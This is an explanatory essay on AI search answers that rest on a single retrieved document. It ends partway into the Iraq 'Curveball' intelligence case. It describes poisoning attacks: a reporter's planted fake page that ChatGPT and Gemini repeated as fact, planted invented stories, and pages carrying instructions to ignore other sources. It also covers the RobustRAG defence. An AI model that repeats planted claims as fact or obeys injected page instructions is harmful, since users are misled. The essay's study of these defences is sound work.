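# Should AI answers that rest on a single retrieved document be refused, hedged or qualified?

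## How an AI answer comes to rest on one document

Many AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its ordinary search results, search before they answer. They fetch documents that seem relevant to the question and write a reply with links to some of them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a language model (the program that writes the text) use facts that were missing from its training data. Sometimes, though, all the support that the search finds for a claim traces back to one source, and the reply states the claim as flatly as something every encyclopedia agrees on.

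In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, tested whether AI chatbots would repeat a false claim from a single web page. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the ranking. Gemini followed the page almost word for word, both in its own app and in AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude either did not repeat the ranking or was slower to pick it up.

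When Gizmodo tried the question later, the answers had changed. Google's overview now read that "there are no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating". ChatGPT first produced a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real data, it mentioned Germain's title but dismissed it, explaining that the information online "mainly stems from a single misleading or humorous source". It linked to the original page and to follow-ups about the experiment. This was roughly the answer users needed on the first day, but by the time Gizmodo asked, Germain's own account of the trick was also online. The episode shows that a chatbot can describe how thin the support for a claim is, but not whether it would have noticed without that help.

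Google responded publicly on May 15, 2026, by clarifying in its rules for website owners that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers (PPC Land, 2026). The definition of spam used to mention only deceiving users and manipulating rankings, and it now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). The clarification added no new rule. Under the policy, Google may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results. That may deter some people from planting pages, but it doesn't address the risk that an honest page is wrong and happens to be the only one on its subject.

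### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program converts each document in a collection into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and stores the embeddings in an index. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a question arrives. The system converts the question into an embedding in the same way, retrieves the few documents that match it best, and adds them to the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from the question and the documents together.

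Systems that search the open web use a search engine's index and add steps that *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes. A language model first rewrites the question as several queries. The search engine returns its top results for each query, the system summarizes those pages, and the model uses the summaries to write an answer with citations. Google calls the rewriting "query fan-out". Its guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which leads to separate searches for herbicides and for ways of removing weeds without chemicals. This broadens the search, but if only one page covers a subject, every query may return that page.

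How does the retriever decide what matches? Older methods count how often the words of the question occur in a document, giving rare words more weight. Newer ones compare embeddings. Both produce a score, and in the formal version of RAG the scores become weights:

$$P(d \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s(x,d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\,s(x,d')}} \qquad\qquad P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} P(y \mid x, d)\, P(d \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer, $d$ a retrieved document and $s(x,d)$ its score. In the formula on the right, each document contributes to the answer in proportion to its weight. In the formula on the left, that weight depends on how the document's score compares with the scores of the other retrieved documents. If five pages each score 8 for a popular question, each gets a weight of 0.2. If one page scores a mediocre 3 for an obscure question and four barely related pages score 0, the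 mediocre page gets a weight of about 0.83. If it is the only page in the pool, its weight is exactly 1, however poor the match. Many working systems skip the weighted sum and just paste the passages into the model's input, so the model gets the text without any number showing that it was chosen only because nothing better was retrieved.

The score $s(x,d)$ has no term for reliability. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and an AI-written post on the same topic can get similar embeddings, which leaves a standard retriever with no basis for ranking the guideline higher. They multiplied each score by a reliability factor, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a small test with 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately false, the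 false documents' share of the top five results fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. The factor cannot help when there is only one candidate document, because that document still ranks first after its score is reduced.

Commercial search engines do better than the textbook version. Google builds its AI features on the ranking and quality systems of ordinary search, and independent evidence suggests that this works to some extent. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were on the whole more credible than the other results on the first page. But a search engine can pick the more credible page only when it has several to choose from, and trending topics probably have plenty.

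The links come last, and readers can't reliably tell from them what the search found. According to *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), a system can retrieve pages without citing them, write from what the model learned in training, or choose an answer first and add citations afterwards. One link under a sentence may therefore mean that the search found a single page, or that it found thirty and the system displayed one.

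### Where lone sources turn up

An AI answer is especially likely to rest on one document when the topic is rare. In May 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched across the United States, someone asked Google how many rocks a person should eat, and the overview drew on a piece of satire. In *AI Overviews*, a post about what had gone wrong, Google called this a "data void" because almost nobody had asked the question before and hardly any pages treated it seriously. A geological software company had also republished the satire on its website, which made it look more credible.

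In 2026, ProPublica reporters researching a Texas businessman found the website of a company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The site listed more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs around the world. Its phone numbers were dead, its executives had left no trace online, and the page's code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder. The company legally existed, but everything on the site appeared to be fiction. Google's AI Overview described it as an operating business. When the reporters searched for an industry award without naming the company, the Overview listed it among the notable winners. Google's spokesperson said that for uncommon search terms "there might not be high quality information published that matches the query".

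On familiar subjects, a model gets some protection from its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored during training. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) tested several systems on 249 questions about capital cities. One GPT-based system answered every question correctly without searching, while Google's AI Overviews gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, the country. Stored knowledge could catch an error like that, but it can't help a model check claims about a recently invented hot-dog contest.

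Breaking news creates the same gap for a few hours or days, because the event is too recent for the training data and little has been reported about it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested 56 invented stories, each with one web page behind it, on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The invented material appeared in 31% of 504 answers. Stories tied to a recent event were the most likely to appear, with odds about 3.6 times the average. The researchers suspect this is because the systems favor recent pages, but they can't confirm it from their data.

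Private collections are different because a company's files may hold only one document on a point. Often one is enough, as with the staff handbook, which sets the rule on parental leave, so a second copy would add nothing. A consultant's memo forecasting next year's sales may also be the only document on its subject. It deserves much less trust than the handbook, but the retriever treats them the same way.

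### Support, truth and corroboration

Suppose someone asks when the footbridge in a small town opened. The search finds one page, on the local history society's website, which gives the year as 1931. Discussions of AI search often conflate three questions about this answer: whether the page gives that year, whether the bridge opened then, and whether any source independent of the page also gives 1931.

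*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the usual distinction between factuality, which is whether a claim is true, and attribution, which is whether the cited evidence entails it. Germain's page fully supported the claim that he was the champion, so a checker that compared the chatbots' answers with their source would have passed them.

AI answers are also often correct without being fully supported by their sources. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Oumi on 1,609 AI Overviews that answered difficult factual questions. About 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and supported by their sources in every claim. The second standard is much stricter because an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, even about something the user didn't ask. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports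 that Google objected that the benchmark was flawed and unlike real searches.

Other measurements are lower. Counting single claims, Webb found a third of them unsupported. Xu and colleagues split overviews into 98,020 claims and found 11% unsupported. The sources contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and a further 7% did not appear in the source text that could be retrieved. The studies used different questions and checked claims against different text. Oumi compared each claim with the highlighted fragment of the cited page, while Xu and colleagues collected whole pages, where a claim can easily have support outside the highlight. Xu and colleagues also found that a source's credibility was largely unrelated to how faithfully the overview reported it, so on this evidence, better sources would not fix misreporting.

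Corroboration means support from at least one further independent source, and independence takes some work to establish. If three travel blogs also give 1931 but all copied the history society, they add no independent support, because they share its evidence root, the original record or observation from which the date comes. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a diagram of four answers that all read "1945". One rests on two independent roots; another has three citations that lead back to a single root. In the other two, the search had found conflicting evidence, which one answer ignores and the other cites as if it agreed. A test that looks only at the final answer gives all four full marks. Of 256 real answers that had passed a correctness check, 33.2% cited several web addresses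 that shared a single root.

The three questions also differ in how far a system can settle them. It can check support by reading the page. To check corroboration, it has to search further and trace who copied whom. The user cares about truth, which in a case like the footbridge the system can only infer from support, corroboration and what it knows about the source.

### What the system can do next

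With the history society's page in hand and nothing else, a system has five options.

| Response | The footbridge answer |
|---|---|
| Assert | "The footbridge opened in 1931." |
| Refuse | "I can't give a reliable opening date for the footbridge." |
| Hedge | "The footbridge probably opened in 1931." Or, with a number: "1931 (about 75% confident)." |
| Qualify | "According to the local history society, the footbridge opened in 1931. I found no other source for the date." |
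| Search again | No answer yet. The system looks for the council's minutes and the local newspaper of the time. |

Assertion is common. Guerra and colleagues found their invented material cited or used in 149 answers, and 109 of those carried no warning. Adding a link does not turn an assertion into a qualified claim, because the sentence still states the date as fact. Google's revised hot-dog answer looks like a refusal, but it is also an assertion because it claims that no such journalists are known.

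A hedged answer expresses less confidence in a claim and need not give a reason. A qualified answer attributes the claim to a named source and discloses that it is the only one. The difference matters when grading such systems. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which gave fabricated local files to research agents, instructs its grader to count a false claim against an agent only if the report adopts it as fact, not if the report merely quotes or summarises the file.

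An agent that searches again still faces the choice if the second search finds nothing. *DUET* (2026), a paper on solver and grader agents that develop together, includes instructions for an agent that cannot retrieve a figure. The agent should first rephrase the query or try a different source. If genuine attempts fail, it should either leave the figure out or label it an unverified estimate. If exactly one retrieved page contains the figure, the agent should say so plainly, in words like "confirmed in one retrieved source".

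That is one of at least four ways to handle a claim that has only one source. The strictest is to search again for a second, independent source and refuse to make the claim if none turns up. Another is to state the claim with confidence that reflects the quality of the source, in words or as a number. A third is to attribute the claim to a named source, disclose that no other was found, and let the reader judge. A fourth is to ignore the number of sources and assert or refuse the claim based on the quality of the one it has, on the view that a single excellent document is enough even though ten bad ones would not be.

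## The case for withholding a claim until a second source is found

Under the strictest policy, a system that had found only the history society's page would give no date for the footbridge. Courts and historians have long used versions of this rule, and most of their reasons also apply to AI search.

### One witness is no witness

Deuteronomy 19:15 forbids convicting anyone on the word of one witness and requires two or three. Roman law adopted a similar rule in 334, when the emperor Constantine ordered judges to disregard the testimony of a lone witness, even a senator. Later lawyers shortened the principle to *testis unus, testis nullus* ("one witness is no witness").

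The rule was so strict that a judge could not make an exception even for a senator on the grounds that senators are usually honest. It suited criminal courts because a judge who hears one witness has no other testimony to compare, and a confident liar can sound just like an honest person. Most people also think it worse to convict the innocent than to let the guilty go, so a court can accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions.

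The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses what reason a hearer has to believe a speaker they know nothing in particular about, who may be lying, mistaken or unclear. The entry limits the question to brief assertions, because a longer account can gain some support from its coherence. A search system that reads one sentence about a footbridge on an unfamiliar website is in nearly the same position as this hearer.

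The strict rule would also have prevented many of the failures that reporters and researchers have found in AI search. A system that required a second independent source would not have repeated any of the invented stories that Guerra and colleagues planted, however recent or well written the pages were.

### The historians' rule

*Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1904), a manual by two Sorbonne historians first published in French in 1898, makes a detailed case for a similar rule in scholarship. It starts from the natural sciences, where nobody is supposed to rest a conclusion on a single observation. A historical document, it argues, is a poor sort of observation, because its author may have had a bad view, written years later or repeated what someone else said. A historian who checks for these problems can conclude at most that the author was probably right.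 Greater certainty requires agreement between separate observers, because people tend to make different mistakes.

When only one document reports a fact, as is usual outside recent history, Langlois and Seignobos say historians should do what scientists do with an isolated observation: quote it under the observer's name and draw no conclusion. A historian may write "Thucydides states" but has no right to go further.

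A rule against the flat assertion "The footbridge opened in 1931" is milder than withholding the claim, because it still allows "The history society states that the footbridge opened in 1931". Anyone who wants an AI system to withhold the second sentence too needs an extra premise, for instance that readers will ignore the attribution.

The manual's best argument for strictness is that historians who ignore the rule come to accept any statement that no other document contradicts, and so sound most certain about the periods they know least about. Only Herodotus describes the wars of the Medes, and only Gregory of Tours tells the adventures of the Frankish queen Fredegund, so historians argue about these less than about the French Revolution, which hundreds of contemporaries described in conflicting ways.

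Eyewitness accounts of a single evening can conflict just as badly. Timothy Good collected a hundred accounts of Abraham Lincoln's assassination and its aftermath. Vridar (2015), a blog about ancient history and the Bible, quotes the historian David Henige comparing them to *Rashomon*, the film in which every witness tells a different story. If 99 of the accounts had disappeared, the last one would probably read as a clear record of the night. Similarly, when an AI search returns only one page, the model has no conflicting account to make it hesitate. A second-source rule would make it wait for another source before stating the claim.

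The American historian Louis Gottschalk stated a rule closer to the legal one in *Understanding History* (1950), where he wrote that historians generally accept only those details that rest on the independent testimony of two or more reliable witnesses, though he allowed exceptions. Richard Carrier, who writes polemically about early Christianity, quotes the four tests that Gottschalk set for each detail. They ask whether the original witness was able to tell the truth, whether the witness was willing to, whether the surviving document reports the witness accurately, and whether there is independent corroboration. Gottschalk considered a witness's general credibility "weak corroboration at best". On this view, a history society's record of getting most dates right is only slight evidence that this one is correct.

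A looser version of the historians' rule circulates online as a seven-step list, often under the names of the German historian Ernst Bernheim and of Langlois and Seignobos. Its first step allows historians to consider an event proved if all the sources agree. Langlois and Seignobos warn against this, since the sources may have copied one another. The list also allows a historian who has confirmed parts of a source to trust the rest, whereas Langlois and Seignobos assess each statement separately. Where two sources conflict and nothing else can decide between them, the list recommends common sense. They recommend drawing no conclusion if both statements are suspect, and they distrust common sense because it depends on what a person is used to. Their example is a peasant who would find a telephone less believable than a ghost. Like their manual, the list does not treat a majority of sources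 as settling a question. But a developer who followed the list would build a much more permissive search system than their manual supports.

### Why agreement is not enough

Ten documents that repeat one observation give a historian only one observation. Langlois and Seignobos compare counting them separately to counting a hundred printed copies of a book as a hundred documents. They also argue that agreement between two statements proves nothing until a historian has shown that the statements are independent.

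Two people who watch the same event notice different things, so if two accounts give the same details in the same order, one probably comes from the other or both come from a third. This leads to a rule the manual calls paradoxical, that a partial match proves more than a perfect one. Suppose two websites both write that a footbridge opened in 1931, in heavy rain, with the mayor and a brass band present. They almost certainly share a source. Now suppose the council's accounts record a final payment to the builder in April 1931, and a resident's diary mentions crossing the new bridge that June. These records are much better evidence that the bridge opened in 1931, even though they agree on very little.

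Separate accounts of an event are not always independent. One author may describe the event twice and repeat the first version in the second. Several observers may let one person write the account for all of them, or they may share an interest or prejudice that leads them to the same mistake. Langlois and Seignobos call observations certainly independent only when they come from different authors who belonged to different groups and worked under different conditions. They admit that observations rarely meet this standard outside modern history.

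A second source is useful only if it could have disagreed with the first. The philosopher Peter Kosso gives an example from ancient Greece, in a passage Neil Godfrey reprints in *Historical Research*. Diodorus and Thucydides agree about many events, but Diodorus may have taken much of his material from Thucydides. If he did, Kosso points out, comparing the two tests neither of them, because the comparison was never likely to turn up a conflict.

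The second source need not be a text. Modern visitors can compare Pausanias's descriptions of the monuments and landscapes of Greece with what remains. Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, in a textbook quoted in Vridar's *How historians work* (2012), trust oral accounts only as far as other kinds of evidence, such as archaeology, confirm them. For the footbridge, a date carved into the stonework might be enough. But if the history society took the date on its page from that carving, finding the carving would replace a second-hand source with the original without adding an independent one.

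The strict policy is therefore harder to automate than it sounds. A system that only waits for a second link will accept copies, which were common in the answers Zhao and colleagues examined. To follow the historians, a system would have to trace where each page got its information and treat the pages as one source if it couldn't.

### What historians do with a single text

Few historians of the ancient world could follow the rule in its full form. The New Testament scholar Craig Blomberg objects that if scholars demanded corroboration consistently, they would have to throw out most of accepted ancient history. Vridar's *Historical sources* shows that he supports this by quoting the historian G. J. Renier, who would provisionally accept the stories in Livy and Gregory of Tours because there is no other way of knowing them. Langlois and Seignobos had used Gregory as an example of what historians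 should stop accepting. The two views differ less in practice, because a historian who accepts Gregory's story provisionally and one who writes "Gregory says" would both include it.

Langlois and Seignobos make their own exceptions, mostly based on the kind of claim a document makes. One document is enough to prove that somebody held an idea, because it contains the idea. A staff handbook proves its own rules in the same way. They also accept obvious, elementary facts from a single text, and note that historians describe the institutions of the Gauls and Germans from Caesar and Tacitus alone. They concede that this is not strictly logical, but think mistakes about such things are rare enough to risk. Large facts, such as the existence of a city or a long war, are also hard to get wrong. By these standards, a system could accept from the history society alone that the town has a footbridge,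 but not the year it opened, which is the kind of detail people misremember.

Statements against the author's own interest also get more credit, because people seldom lie to make themselves look bad. This test correctly sorts some of the cases from AI search. Germain's hot-dog ranking and the Brownsville company's list of employees and oil hubs would fail because they flattered their authors, while a manufacturer's page that admits a fault in its own product would pass. But Langlois and Seignobos warn that historians often misuse the test. Charles IX of France may have been boasting when he declared himself responsible for the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre, and an Athenian who speaks ill of Athenians may be attacking a rival party. To apply the test, a reader has to know what impression the author wanted to make, which is often guesswork with an anonymous web page.

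American judges do not let a jury convict on a confession alone. In a 2005 ruling excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, a federal appeals court required "substantial independent evidence" that the statement was trustworthy. This standard is weaker than requiring a second witness to the crime, but the evidence must still come from outside the confession.

Weak evidence for several related facts can also become stronger when the facts fit together. If one document places a king in Paris on Monday and another places him a day's ride away on Tuesday, each makes the other easier to believe without proving it. Langlois and Seignobos accept this fit as a kind of certainty, although they cannot give a precise rule for how closely the facts must be connected. A search system could likewise look for facts related to the claim, such as when the road to the footbridge was built.

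When nothing outside a text can confirm it, readers have to judge it by internal evidence. Thucydides, the main source for the Peloponnesian War, almost never names his informants, and Vridar's *How a historian establishes what happened when we only have the words* (2018) explains that his critics can only ask whether he contradicts himself, gives exact details and treats both sides fairly. Kosso accepts these as signs of care, but in the passage that Godfrey reprints he doubts whether historians can use them to tell truth from clever fiction. That doubt is more serious on today's web, because a language model can produce a consistent, detailed and balanced page about something that never happened, at almost no cost.

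The hardest case for the strict rule comes from *Just One Witness* (1992), an essay by the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg. It begins in May 1348, during the Black Death, when a mob killed the Jewish community of La Baume, a village in Provence. One man survived because he was away in Avignon, and he left a short written record of the massacre. Under a rule that one witness is no witness, historians would have to leave the massacre out. Ginzburg argued that law and history have different rules and that a legal principle cannot safely be applied to history. A strict rule would also benefit killers who left only one survivor. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when only one person has so far reported an abuse.

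### The rule as an algorithm

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that uses something close to the historians' method to limit the damage a planted page can do. When a model reads all the retrieved pages together, a single page can carry false facts or even an instruction to ignore the rest. RobustRAG shows the model one page at a time, collects a separate answer from each, and then combines the answers.

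Suppose a search for the footbridge returns five pages. Four give the date as 1931, and a planted one gives 1913. The system answers the question five times, using a different page each time, and takes the most common answer. The planted page can change only the answer based on it, so 1931 wins by four votes to one.

For some questions the researchers can prove that no planted page, whatever its text, could change the result. Let $v_1$ be the number of honest pages that support the leading answer, $v_2$ the number that support the runner-up, and $k'$ the largest number of planted pages to guard against. The leading answer is safe if

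$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

In the example, all four honest pages support 1931, so it leads by 4 and one planted page cannot overturn it. If instead two of the honest pages gave 1931, one gave 1928 and one gave no date, the lead would be only 1. A planted page giving 1928 would then tie the vote at two each, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Now suppose the search returns only the history society's page. The answer will then follow that page, whether it is accurate or somebody planted it. RobustRAG has nothing to combine in this case, and Xiang and colleagues note that with a single group of pages, even one bad passage can control the output. They consider the problem solvable only when useful, genuine pages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a human reader could not work out the answer from the pages.

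Plain voting works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords. It takes the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those that fall below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the pages again. A threshold of two amounts to the rule in Deuteronomy, because a keyword that only one page supports goes no further. But the threshold is not always two. In the main tests with short answers, it was

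$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

where $n$ is the number of pages from which the model could extract an answer. Since counts are whole numbers, this works out as follows.

| Pages that yielded an answer | Pages that must support a keyword |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 |
| 11 or more | 3 |

The researchers lowered the threshold for small numbers of pages so that the filter would not remove every keyword. As a result, RobustRAG requires a second source when there are plenty of pages but not when there are few, which is when someone strict about corroboration would insist on it most. A developer could easily keep the threshold at two and have the system reply "I don't know" when no keyword survives, but that would also discard the true answers that only one page contains.

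Another version combines the model's predictions word by word. For each next word, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives after reading each page separately. If the leading word is not far enough ahead of the next, the system uses the word that the model would have chosen without any pages. For biographies, the researchers required a lead of more than 1 in one setting and more than 4 in the other. A single page cannot meet either threshold, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the model writes from memory. The system still gives an answer, and if asked about the footbridge, it might ignore the history society and make up a year.

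Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten Google Search pages per question and allowed for one planted page. On 100 short-answer questions about recent news, the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly with the keyword method and 69% with ordinary RAG when no pages were planted. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions. With Llama 2, another small model, planted instructions took over the answers to 97% of the questions under ordinary RAG and 12% under the keyword method. When half of the ten pages were planted, the researchers could not guarantee any correct answers. The models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the arithmetic of the votes still applies.

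RobustRAG's bigger weakness is that it counts pages without checking where their information came from. It reads each page separately, which stops one page from influencing how the model reads the others, but the pages may still share a source. If four travel blogs copied an error from the history society, the error gets five votes, whereas Langlois and Seignobos would have traced the copies before counting. An attacker who publishes six pages can also outvote four genuine ones. The guarantee holds only if the number of bad pages stays below a limit that the designers have to assume.

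RobustRAG can also put several pages into each group. With groups of three, the word-by-word version recovered the seven percentage points of accuracy it had lost on the news questions, but larger groups mean fewer votes and therefore weaker guarantees. ReliabilityRAG (2025), from a team that included some of the same researchers, looks for a large set of documents that do not contradict one another and favors those the search engine ranked higher, so it takes into account the quality of sources as well as their number. But a lone document passes this check automatically, because there is no other document to contradict it.

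### Historians can wait

Someone who asks an AI system whether two medicines are safe to take together may need to decide tonight, and both taking them and skipping them carry risks. That person may be unable to leave the question open, as a historian with one weak document can, and has no default like a court's acquittal when it lacks a second witness. If the only page the system found is a warning, withholding it could do more harm than repeating it.

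Refusing also protects users less than it seems to, because the page stays online and they can still find it with an ordinary search and read it without any caution attached. A historian's colleagues at least learn from a footnote that Gregory of Tours is the only source, but a user told only "I can't give a reliable date" doesn't learn that a source exists.

In other respects the strict rule suits AI search better than it suits history. Historians usually cannot find more evidence from the sixth century, because what has survived is a matter of luck. A search system can try again in seconds, so if a second source exists, the user loses only a little time. Some people also write web pages to deceive AI systems, and a second-source rule would make this somewhat harder. They could still get around the rule by publishing a second page under another name, unless the system also checked that the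 sources were independent.

The rule is most persuasive for accusations, the kind of claim it was made for. If one unknown website says that a named doctor has committed fraud, a false answer could end the doctor's career, and the person asking can usually wait for a second search. Even then, Ginzburg's survivor is a reason not to assume that withholding the claim is harmless, since the website might belong to the first patient to speak up. The rule is less persuasive for the footbridge, where the worst likely outcome is a wrong date in a school project.

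## The case for grading the source and stating a degree of confidence

An army officer who has one report that the enemy will attack a camp tomorrow can't wait for a second source, and people could die if the officer withholds it. Intelligence services usually pass such a report on with a grade, so that the commander knows how far to trust it. An AI system could do the same with the footbridge's date, giving the year as 1931 and stating how likely it is to be right, based on the history society's record for accuracy and how well the date fits with other facts.

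### Two grades for every report

The best-known grading system is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. An officer gives the source a letter and the information a number, and should judge the two independently. The letter reflects the source's track record, as Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*. The number reflects how likely the particular report is to be true. The labels below come from *Admiralty Scale*, a version of the code for software. The middle column summarizes definitions from the US Army field manual FM 2-22.3, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces.

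| Source reliability | What the letter means | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | No doubts, and a history of complete reliability | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | Minor doubts, and mostly valid information so far | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | Doubts, but some valid information in the past | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | Significant doubts, but some valid information in the past | 4: Doubtful |
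| E: Unreliable | A history of invalid information | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | Too little information to tell | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any number, so a trusted informant with an absurd story might get A5. F and 6 mean that the officer can't judge. They aren't the lowest grades, and an F source may turn out to be excellent.

Under the Army's definition, information gets a 1 only if independent sources confirm it. The best possible grade for a claim from a single source is therefore A2, where 2 means "probably true". Here the historians' rule limits how confident anyone may be in the claim, but no longer keeps it from the reader.

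Here is how three documents from earlier examples might fare, assuming that the history society has mostly been right about local dates.

| Document and claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| History society's page: the footbridge opened in 1931 | B2 | Good record, and the date fits what is known about the road |
| Staff handbook: the rule on parental leave | A2 | The company's own current rules, but no second source |
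| Brownsville company's website: more than 850 employees | F6, later E5 | Unknown at first; dead phone numbers and untraceable executives after some checking |

The handbook's grade is too low because missing confirmation counts as a weakness under the code, even for a document that sets the rule itself. The Brownsville site, however, does need confirmation, and F6 is the only justified grade until somebody calls the phone numbers. F6 will also be the right first grade for many pages by people the system has never come across.

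Germain's hot-dog page shows why the code needs both scales. A grader who looked up his record as a reporter might well have given him a B for reliability, even though he was lying. A low credibility rating could still have flagged the claim, because there was no other record of the contest.

### What officers do with the grades

The code depends on officers judging the source and the information separately, and early studies found that they mostly didn't. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarizes a 1968 study of an Army field exercise by Baker, McKendry and Mace. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grades. Of the graded reports, 87% had a matching letter and number, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% had the same grade, B2. A commander learns very little from a grade that appears on about three-quarters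 of graded reports, and users would learn just as little from an AI system that described almost every claim as "likely".

In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with their instructors' answers. The officers disagreed with the instructors on the letter about one time in seven and on the number about half the time. A flowchart that broke each decision into simple questions made no difference.

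Samet then studied how 37 Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers read the grades. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, each captain read two reports, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and chose which attack was more likely. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the attack predicted by the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

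In another task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of the two grades, and estimated the chance of each possible value for the missing grade. If the scales were independent, knowing the letter would not help predict the number. Ten captains treated the scales as independent and gave all six values equal chances. The other 27 expected the grades to match.

Samet thought the majority were being reasonable. When an officer knows nothing else about a report, he pointed out, the best estimate of its accuracy is the reliability of its source. A search system with a claim from a single source is in a similar position. It can still check whether the claim is plausible or serves the author's interests, but the number adds much less than it would if there were other reports to compare.

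The captains also translated grades into probabilities. On average they gave a B2 report an 81% chance of being true, an A2 report 86% and an A5 report 38%. A drop of one step in the number lowered the estimate about as much as a drop of two steps in the letter. The captains largely agreed on how the grades ranked, but their probability estimates varied widely. For a source graded "fairly reliable", with no number attached, individual estimates ran from 40% to 80%.

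The captains weren't always consistent with themselves either. Kelly and colleagues note that in a third of cases, the probabilities a captain later gave the same grades either conflicted with his choice between two camps or were tied.

Samet left F and 6, the ratings for "cannot be judged", out of both the camp choices and the probability estimates because no number could sensibly represent them. This omission matters more for the web than it did for the Army. A developer who wants a percentage on every answer will be tempted to turn "cannot be judged" into 50%, which would look like a measurement even though nothing had been measured.

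Samet recommended replacing the two grades with a single probability that a report is true. The intelligence service would still keep a running record of how often each source had been right, perhaps with a separate record for each subject. A history society, for example, might have a good record on bridges and a poor one on medicine. Samet also recognized that the main difficulty is calibration, meaning that 70% of the reports given a 70% chance of being true should turn out to be true. He expected that officers would need training and feedback to get near that.

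#### When the two grades disagree

People seem likely to struggle most with a grade like A5, where the letter and the number conflict. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported this effect in experiments with 57 participants. Each participant rated the accuracy of information with various grades, and rated some grades twice. The two ratings of the same grade appeared to differ more when the letter and number conflicted.

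Kelly and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the 2023 team, tried to confirm this with 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and the UK and 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades without any reports attached and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They gave every rating except trustworthiness twice. This time the analysts' ratings shifted most when the letter and number matched, and least when the two were moderately far apart.

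The scoring is the likely explanation. Matching grades such as A1 and E5 get ratings near the ends of the scale, where the 2023 formula tended to produce smaller errors. The new formula mildly penalizes extreme ratings instead. When Kelly and colleagues applied it to the 2023 data, the original finding disappeared there too.

That doesn't show that conflicting grades are easy to use, since the new formula weakly suggests the opposite. The fairest comparison is probably between grades whose average ratings all fall near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may be somewhat harder to read consistently, but the evidence is weak.

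Two other results are more reliable. In both groups, better letter and number grades raised every kind of rating, so people do take the grades into account. The public's ratings also followed a similar pattern to the analysts', which suggests that ordinary readers could make some sense of a graded answer. It may also mean that the analysts weren't especially expert, since only 62% knew the scales beforehand.

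### How one informant became "high confidence"

Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies said they had "high" confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, but that confidence rested mainly on one man whom they had not been allowed to question.

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, notes that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had appeared at a German refugee center in 1999. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports in which he described mobile factories for biological weapons.

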